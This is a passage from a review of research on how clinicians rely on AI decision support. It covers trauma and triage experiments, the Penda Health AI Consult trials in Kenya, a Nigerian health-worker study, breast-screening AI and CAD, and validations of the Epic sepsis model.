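| Clinician's first answer | Recommendation | Changed to the recommended answer | Kept first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 51 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | 29 |

The clinicians' relative AI reliance was therefore 23% and their relative self-reliance 94%. They resisted bad advice well, but mostly because they seldom changed their minds. "Considering" a recommendation rarely meant following it. Because the figures count decisions, not people, they don't show whether the 12 clinicians who said they ignored the advice actually did.

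The experiment does not settle whether a system should recommend or only inform. Clinicians were right more often with the summary and recommendations than with no help (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70), but the comparison with the summary alone was inconclusive (1.44, 0.96 to 2.14). The changes of mind in the table also add up to a net gain of 13 correct answers in 408 decisions, too small to account for the whole improvement.

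Recommendations appeared only after the clinician had heard all the findings, and in 134 of the 408 decisions they came too late because the clinician had already moved on to the next case. Mastrianni and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and time. An early recommendation might stop a team from preparing blood that a child doesn't need, but it would be based on little information. A later one would be more accurate, but the team might already be committed to a plan. They infer this trade-off from how clinicians work. The experiment didn't measure it, because every recommendation came at the end. Decision times did not differ significantly between the types of support.

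### Fear of blame

Doctors in both parts of the study worried about what would happen if they overruled the system. Those interviewed feared legal consequences, especially if the hospital stored the recommendation in the patient's record. Some participants in the experiment thought their colleagues might lose trust in them. A surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. Another resident thought overruling it would be hard but possible, since doctors already disagree with test results.

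Fear of blame can lead a doctor to follow advice she distrusts. Suppose she thinks a recommendation has a 40% chance of being right, and that wrongly following it would harm the patient as much as wrongly rejecting it. She should overrule it for the patient's sake. But suppose she expects twice as much blame for an error made against recorded advice as for one made in line with it. Her expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she follows the advice and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if she overrules it, so following it is safer for her. If the hospital instead punished doctors mainly for accepting bad advice, the same reasoning could lead her to reject advice she believed.

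These comments show that some clinicians have this fear, but not how often it changes a decision. The patients were simulated children, so no participant could be sued. Researchers could learn more by telling a random half of participants that a review board would see both the system's recommendation and their answer. Mastrianni and colleagues call for clear policies on who is responsible when a doctor and a system disagree. Such policies might change how much doctors rely on a system without changing their trust scores.

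### Trust in systems with similar priorities

One surgeon in the trauma experiment objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data". The objection is strongest in triage after a disaster, when a medic with too few supplies has to choose whom to treat first. Experts disagree about such choices, and the patients' outcomes may not show who was right.

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a programme at the US military's research agency that aims to develop algorithms that share the decision-making attributes of trusted people, and to score how closely they match. An attribute is a priority that someone applies across many cases, such as how strongly a medic favours patients from her own unit. *ALIGN* (2025) describes how a prompt can give a language model such a priority. When prompted to show a strong concern for moral desert, the model chose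 to treat a person who had tried to stop a thief ahead of the thief.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, who evaluate the programme, studied 64 military medical staff. They assessed each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by three AIs and asked how far they trusted each: one with similar attributes, one with very different attributes and one left unadjusted. Participants gave higher ratings to decision makers that resembled them (a correlation of about 0.22). When they had to delegate decisions to either the similar AI or the unadjusted one, they chose the similar one 85% of the time. A 2025 journal article on the same question, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, reached the conclusion in its title.

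The two results differ greatly in strength. A correlation of 0.22 means that similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The figure of 85% comes from a forced choice, in which nobody could refuse both systems. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) allowed refusal in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. Their 121 participants considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children, and saw advice from three AI advisers built around their own values. Later they chose which adviser, if any, to use for new tasks. They rejected all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, but in 38% when it would act for them. Medics might answer differently, but preferring the more similar of two systems does not show a willingness to let either make the decision.

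### Is trust based on similarity warranted?

If no answer is objectively correct, a medic who has to hand over some decisions may reasonably want them made as she would have made them. A system that applies her priorities is then more dependable for her purposes than one that doesn't.

However, a system that shares a user's priorities may still be incompetent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether it is rational to delegate to an agent depends on its values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions open to it. Suppose that one system shares a medic's priorities for 95% of patients but judges their injuries correctly for only 70%, while another shares her priorities for 80% and judges injuries correctly for 95%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the first system gets both right for about 67% of patients and the second for 76%. A medic who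 knew only how closely each system's priorities matched her own would choose the worse system.

In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, a study from the same DARPA programme, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) asked 263 civilians with no medical training to assess an AI's decisions in simulated triage. Participants trusted the AI more when it had made the same choice as they had (odds ratio 1.87), but agreement with an untrained person is poor evidence that a triage decision is sound. Explanations had the greatest effect on participants who already agreed with the AI, so they seem to have reinforced trust more than created it.

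The medic may also hold values that a hospital or army should not reproduce. The attributes McVay and colleagues list include favouring one's own unit and prioritising patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation. A medic who strongly favours her own unit may trust a system that does the same, but a wounded civilian has no reason to. Her trust is warranted as a prediction of what the system will do, but it doesn't show that the system ought to do it.

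Similarity to the user is also less useful in an adviser than in a substitute, because an adviser that reasons like the user is likely to share the user's mistakes. People may sense this. When Park and colleagues asked participants which adviser they would consult about a dilemma, the most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, was one that argued for the opposite decision based on the participant's own values.

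### What patients think

A doctor may also avoid a system because of how using it looks to patients. In vignette experiments that Shaffer and colleagues published in 2013, participants rated a doctor who used a computerised diagnostic aid less favourably than one who made the diagnosis unaided. They did not give lower ratings to a doctor who asked an expert colleague, so they seem to have objected to the computer rather than to the doctor seeking help.

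Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) found that people rated a technician as more expert when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician asked an AI for help or worked without AI. The 166 participants imagined being scanned for a blood clot in the leg and watched a technician do the scan. Patients may take asking for help as a sign of weakness but see monitoring as a routine safeguard, which would explain the difference between the two uses of AI.

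Half the technicians made a mistake and corrected it, so every scan ended well. When Kim and colleagues combined these results with earlier data on academic advisers, they found that mistakes lowered ratings of the human expert but had comparatively little effect on trust in the AI. An expert may therefore lose a patient's confidence over an error that the system helped to correct. However, the study involved technicians, not doctors, and the participants were not real patients with a continuing relationship to protect.

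### Asking staff before deployment

Interviews are most useful for finding problems that a hospital can fix before launch, such as advice that arrives after the team has acted or junior doctors' fear of overruling the system. A few interviews can show that such a problem exists, but not how common it is.

Survey questions with known answers are likely to be more useful than ratings of trust. If radiologists believe that a system misses 1 cancer in 20 when it misses 1 in 5, the hospital has found a mistake it can correct. Some readers in the mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues held a mistaken belief of this kind.

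Self-report cannot measure the conditional miss rate, because a reader who has begun to wait for a mark before recalling doubtful cases may not know that she has changed. A fall in trust scores after launch is a reason to investigate, since staff may have noticed a fault, but steady scores offer little reassurance when faults are easy to overlook. A hospital that tests its staff on cases the system missed can give them a trust questionnaire first and check whether the scores predict what they do.

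## Randomised trials in live patient care

A randomised trial in live care compares patients whose clinicians have a decision-support system with patients whose clinicians do not. It includes things that laboratory experiments fix in advance or leave out, such as how often the system is right, whether busy staff look at it, and whether patients are better off when staff follow it. The fullest evidence of this kind on language models comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

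### AI Consult

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one officer says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's notes as she writes them. Each time she finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. About three seconds later she sees a green tick (no concerns), a yellow bell that she may open or ignore, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she doesn't have to change anything (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Michigan Public reports a case in which an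 officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. After a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, she listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits handled by 106 officers. They asked 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, to grade the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits.

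| Type of error | Relative reduction in the first month | Relative reduction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

After the first month, officers with AI Consult made one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that graders found treatment errors in about 49% of visits, down from about 57%. When two graders reviewed the same visit, however, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only modestly better than chance. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

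### Getting officers to act on the alerts

The change after the first month matters as much as the overall result. AI Consult also ran silently for officers who could not see its alerts, which let Penda count the visits that would have ended with an unresolved red alert. At first, 35–40% of visits ended that way in both groups, so the officers who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them.

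Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found most of them sound, and tried to change what officers did. Engineers made the software faster. A respected colleague in each clinic coached the others on using the tool. Managers asked officers to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect medicines. They also told each officer how many of her visits ended in red and how she ranked among her colleagues. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

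A hospital that buys similar software without this effort would probably get results closer to those of the first month. The ranking is also risky because it rewards officers for clearing alerts whether or not the alerts are right. The graders found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment. They found none in the other 32%, where an officer under pressure to clear every alert might have changed a sound plan.

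The officers may also have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult, but did not fall among those without it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a gain in skill, which would be the opposite of deskilling. It could also mean that officers learned to write notes that avoided red alerts. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by switching the alerts off and testing the officers' unaided decisions.

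### The 2026 trial

The 2025 study did not detect a difference in how patients fared. About 39% of patients answered a follow-up call, and of these, 3.8% in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more independent trial whose main outcome was how patients fared. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, although OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two authors held stock options in Penda.

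The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group the patients were in. A panel of Kenyan family doctors then decided which patients had experienced *treatment failure*, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a hospital or other higher-level service, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

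Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. These counts give an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08, meaning the odds of failure were higher with the tool. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool.

The reversal most likely arose because the two groups' patients were split unevenly across clinics. At the largest clinic, Zimmerman, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, regardless of what the officers do, an uneven split can hide a benefit. In the invented figures below, the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics but appears harmful overall because most of its patients attend the clinic with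 the higher failure rate.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between clinics and between officers, which stops one busy officer with many failures from dominating the result. The model's estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

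The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not show that the tool works, because its confidence interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Michigan Public reported the adjusted ratio as a "23% decrease" in treatment failures and noted that it was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

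### What officers did with the red alerts

The family doctors on the panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice much more favourably than the officers' use of it.

| Question | Panel's assessment of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494; mostly 424; neutral 40; somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31; unsafe and inappropriate 11 |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 195; partly 573; not at all 232 |
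| Was the officer's decision to follow it or not justified? | Yes 284; no 716 |

The panel judged every decision, including decisions to follow the advice. Officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions in the last row came from officers who followed some or all of it.

The totals still set a lower limit on under-reliance. At most 82 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice that the panel rated neutral or worse, so at least 634 concerned good advice. Even if those 634 include all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, 439 remain. In at least 44% of the cases, an officer received good advice and did not follow all of it, without a reason the panel considered adequate. The true share is probably higher, since the panel had little cause to object when an officer fully followed good advice.

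Laboratory experiments with planted errors have mostly shown the opposite problem, over-reliance. The results differ partly because the officers had few chances to follow bad advice. The panel judged the advice at all unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 of the 1,000 alerts, so the review does not show that officers would have rejected bad advice.

Acting on advice also takes more work in live care than in most experiments, where participants can change an answer with a click. An officer who accepts a red alert may have to examine the patient again, order a test or withdraw a prescription. Penda first considered having the tool check the notes only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but testing showed that by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back. The trauma teams in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, who also saw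 recommendations late, were similarly reluctant to change their minds.

Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being worth the time. The officer Michigan Public interviewed said the recommendations were seldom wrong but helped her only about half the time. An officer with a full waiting room may reasonably skip a request for a more detailed patient history, and a doctor who later reads the record without time pressure may call that decision unjustified.

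### Better notes or better care

Researchers who study quality of care distinguish *process* (what clinicians do, such as ordering the right test) from *outcomes* (what happens to patients). In the Kenyan trial, AI Consult improved the process measures that the panel took from the notes. Across 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, for the treatment plan and for the completeness of the notes.

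More specific measures of process did not improve. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults and officers without it in 5.5%, a difference compatible with chance. Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever did not differ significantly either, though this comparison included only 315 patients. However, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents per patient lower with the tool, while the language model cost 4 cents.

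Better care may have produced benefits that the trial could not detect. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, and the benefits of treating high blood pressure take years to appear. Outcomes that depend on patients' behaviour can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicines they thought they needed. If so, a tool that prevents needless prescriptions could leave more patients dissatisfied and lead them to return to a clinic.

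A less favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. AI Consult checks the notes and prompts officers to add whatever is missing. The graders then judged those same notes. By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note makes an officer's reasoning look more thorough, even if she would have treated the patient the same way without the tool.

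### Doctors who had seen the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers of notes overestimate the benefit. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients. They wrote a care plan for each patient, received a language model's comments on it, and wrote a revised plan. A doctor then independently examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated both plans without being told which was which. The plans were meant to appear in random order, but a software error fixed the order for the first few weeks, so the researchers analysed the doctors' ratings for later patients only.

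Neither plan affected anyone's treatment, so the study could not measure patient outcomes. Its advantage over the Kenyan studies is that the doctors knew things about the patients that the health workers might have missed or left out of the notes.

The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the clinic doctors found some error in 64% of the original plans, and this share fell by only 0.9 percentage points after revision, which was not significant. The revised plans left out a necessary medicine less often (by 2.5 percentage points) but included more tests of no clinical use (10 per 100 patients, up from 8).

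The results for laboratory tests were similar. For urinary infections and anaemia, the advice led health workers to add 42 tests, of which two were positive. For malaria, they removed 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the model's advice was to make sure the malaria test was positive before giving treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

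Three academic doctors also reviewed the written records of 59 patients. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the originals. The clinic doctors' ratings of the same patients showed a fall of 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic doctors valued the extra care more highly. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right about the long-term risk, but the clinic doctors had met the patients and may have better judged whether more aggressive treatment would succeed.

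This result weakens the evidence from the graded notes in Kenya but does not overturn it. The Kenyan clinical officers had different training, were treating real patients, and used a tool that Penda had spent a year refining. However, the Nigerian study shows that reviewers can rate notes favourably even when someone who has examined the patient sees almost no improvement.

The results also make under-reliance harder to judge. The researchers used another language model to compare each recommendation with the clinic doctor's own plan. About 53% of the recommended changes would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they rejected most of the advice but hardly distinguished good from bad. For every three recommendations they did not follow that would have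 brought the plan closer to the doctor's, there were about two that would have moved it further away. Urging them to follow more advice would therefore have brought many mistakes along with the improvements.

One possible cause was poor information in the health workers' notes. When the researchers instead gave the model the doctor's description of the patient's symptoms, its test recommendations improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's.

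### When doctors stop opening the system

AI Consult runs without a request from the clinician. Penda's first version, in 2024, required the officer to click a button, and officers used it in only about 60% of visits. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a similar experience in a hospital emergency department with SHAKED, a system built on several language models. The researchers followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, one with the system and one without.

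Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within a shift, each additional hour lowered the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

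Yesil attributes the change over a shift to fatigue. The figures fit that explanation but do not establish it, because the department may also get busier as a shift goes on. The decline over the four weeks could have another cause, such as fading novelty or doctors learning when they did not need help. Doctors still favoured the system for some tasks, and the odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

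Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. This is a fair estimate of how installing the system affected waiting time at the hospital, subject to any differences between the two units. It is weak evidence of what the system's advice could achieve if doctors read it, because so many of them did not open the system. If tired doctors make more mistakes, they were also leaving the system unread when they most needed a check.

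### Mammography with fewer second readers

The largest trial gave radiologists advice and also changed their duties. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious findings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. About 90% of all the examinations scored by the software went to a single reader.

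Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the latest results, which cover 105,915 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They compared rates of *interval cancer*, which is cancer found between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Some interval cancers are tumours that the readers missed, and others grew after the screening.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
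|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial designed to show that reading mammograms with AI was not meaningfully worse than double reading. The trial met that aim, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant.

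The sensitivity percentages in the table match the share of all known cancers, screen-detected and interval, that readers found at screening. Based on the rates, the group with AI had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the gain in sensitivity comes from cancers that would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused illness. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up is needed to show whether fewer women die.

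MASAI provides much better evidence about patients than a study of graded notes, because writing quality does not affect whether a woman develops an interval cancer. It provides less evidence about reliance, because it compared two complete ways of working. Its results therefore combine the effects of the marks, the scores, and reserving second readings for the riskiest images. Radiologists may have become more likely to miss cancers that the software scored as low risk, with no colleague to catch the mistake. If so, gains elsewhere made up for it. A screening service considering the same arrangement can use the overall result directly, but the trial did not test using only the marks with two readers for every woman.

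### Harm that a trial can miss

None of these studies found that a system harmed patients overall, but this is weak evidence that the systems' rare errors are harmless. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalised. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio, 0.30 to 1.94, runs from a large reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. If bad advice had put one extra patient in every 1,000 in hospital, the whole trial would have had about five extra cases, too few to distinguish from chance. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare, and decided not to extend the trial.

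Even a trial of that size would measure only the net effect, in which benefit to some patients can mask harm to others, as the reanalysis of the British CAD trial suggested. Finding that harm requires examining individual cases.

In the 2025 study, Penda did this through its ordinary safety reports. Reviewers examined 12 and found no case in which the advice had created a new danger. In three cases, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which an officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In a different case, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the software had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. The officer may never have seen them, because the alerts did not display reliably at that early stage.

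Safety reports depend on staff noticing that something went wrong and reporting it, so they are least likely to reveal an error of omission, in which an officer is reassured by a green tick and checks no further. The panel's review of 1,000 alerts included only red alerts, so it could not reveal such errors either. In the 2025 study, the graders found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where AI Consult's final response on treatment was green. Nobody has established how many of those errors the officers would have caught without the tick.

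## Observation of systems in routine medical use

A trial covers a limited period, and its users are often new to the system. Once a system is in ordinary use, researchers can compare results before and after it was introduced, or between clinics with and without it. These comparisons can cover hundreds of thousands of patients and include doctors who have used the system for years. But clinics are not assigned the system at random, so differences in results may be due to the kind of clinic that adopted it, or to something else that changed at the same time.

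### CAD in American mammography

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, but by 2001 American radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) recounts this history and puts the national cost of CAD at over $400 million a year. Medicare paid about $7 per examination, and many private insurers paid more than $20.

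The timing suggests that payment drove adoption. The switch from film to digital images probably helped too, because clinics no longer had to scan films before the software could analyse them. A clinic that read 20,000 screening mammograms a year with CAD would have received $140,000 for using it at the Medicare rate, whether or not it found any more cancers.

Some of the early evidence for CAD came from studies in which a radiologist recorded one reading, then recorded a second after seeing CAD's marks. In this design, every cancer she adds in the second reading counts as a gain from CAD, even if she passed over it at first only because she knew that marks were coming. The most optimistic estimate was that CAD raised sensitivity by 20%. Even if that was right, radiologists would have found only about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and Lehman and colleagues calculate that finding it would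 have meant dismissing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

Studies of ordinary practice were less favourable. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues reported on 43 American mammography facilities, seven of which had introduced computer-aided detection (CAD). At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could have been due to chance. Their larger study in 2011 also found lower specificity with CAD and no clear gain in cancer detection.

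CAD's defenders could object that many of these radiologists were still learning to use it, that they were reading film rather than the digital images that were replacing it, and that the facilities and radiologists that chose CAD differed from those that did not. Lehman and colleagues designed their study to address these objections. They analysed 625,625 digital screening examinations from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists, and used cancer registries to find cancers diagnosed within a year.

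| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 examinations | 4.06 | 4.10 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 examinations | 0.76 | 0.62 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result, which is good evidence against the argument about inexperience.

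Radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ with CAD than without it (1.19 versus 0.95 cases per 1,000 examinations). In this condition, the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some cases would never become dangerous. It often appears as calcium deposits, which older CAD programs marked well. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography* (2021) cites sensitivities of 80–100% for these deposits and an increase in false positives.

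The equal detection rates are weaker evidence against CAD than they may seem. A more sensitive test finds extra cancers when a clinic first introduces it, but after a few years it may find about the same number each year, only earlier. But earlier detection should reduce interval cancers, and there was no sign of a reduction.

To deal with self-selection, Lehman and colleagues compared 107 radiologists with themselves, since each had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). A fall of six percentage points would mean about one extra missed cancer per 3,000 women, so the odds ratio does not mean that CAD halved the number of cancers found.

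This is the most worrying result in the study, and it fits the theory that readers treat a missing mark as reassurance, but it rests on few cases. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common among these women as in the whole study, about 230 of them had cancer, and the radiologists missed about 24 of those cancers. Many of the radiologists used CAD at one site and worked without it at another, so comparing them with themselves does not remove differences between workplaces. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and they accept that radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult images.

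The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that CAD caused radiologists to miss cancers. The evidence against a large benefit is much stronger. The objections would overturn it only if some unmeasured difference had hidden a substantial gain in more than half a million examinations.

Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2017 and included it in the price of the mammogram. Developers have since moved to neural networks, which learn from large collections of mammograms instead of looking for features that engineers specified. Many of these programs also score the whole examination for risk, as the software in the MASAI trial did. Lehman's accuracy figures do not apply to these newer programs. Radiologists' responses to the software may have changed less. In the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers used a current system and still found fewer of the cancers that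 it missed.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis from the patient's record. The model recalculates a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's two versions work. The first is a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements to estimate a risk. The second, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients.

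Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, many of them before anyone outside the company had published a thorough test. In 2021, another team led by Wong published such a test, covering 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, with sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's *AUROC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

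At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays and missed 67% of those with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not already received timely antibiotics, so doctors had acted without needing the alert in most of the other cases.

The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which was part of the problem. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and she then receives an alert for a condition she already suspects. Such a model can look accurate when tested on past records but give little useful warning.

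Epic replied that it expected customers to tune the model to their hospital before using it, and that the researchers had not done so. The reply has some merit, because performance varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside evaluations of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. But if tuning only means choosing a different alert threshold, it trades missed cases against false alarms and cannot raise the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. Improving the ranking requires changing the model itself.

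Other teams repeated the test elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports results from two county emergency departments. Wong and colleagues list it among several studies that found the model's first version poor at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk patients or at estimating their risk.

### The second version

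The second version performed better than the first. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it on their own patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. The table shows the second version's results when each site's alert score is set to catch 60% of cases.

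| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Alert score needed | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The same score means different things in different hospitals. Michigan would miss more than 40% of its cases if it used Emory's alert threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would receive many more false alarms if they used Michigan's threshold of 14.

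The figures also leave out some patients whom the model could not help. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by the end of that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan these made up 30% of all patients with sepsis. An alert that catches 60% of the others catches about 42% of the total. Some of the excluded patients were probably too obviously ill to need an alert, but a hospital should not assume that the advertised sensitivity applies to all its patients with sepsis.

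Deciding who had sepsis is also difficult. The researchers counted patients as having it if they had signs of organ failure and a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which may turn a false alarm into a recorded case and make the model look more accurate. It can also prompt treatment that prevents organ failure, which may make a useful warning look like a false alarm. Only the second version's alerts reached staff, so either effect could distort its comparison with the first. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which is evidence against a large net effect, though the two effects could partly cancel each other out.

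For patients it correctly flagged, the model typically gave its warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first sign of suspicion, depending on the site. Some of that time could be valuable if staff acted on the warning, but the evaluation did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

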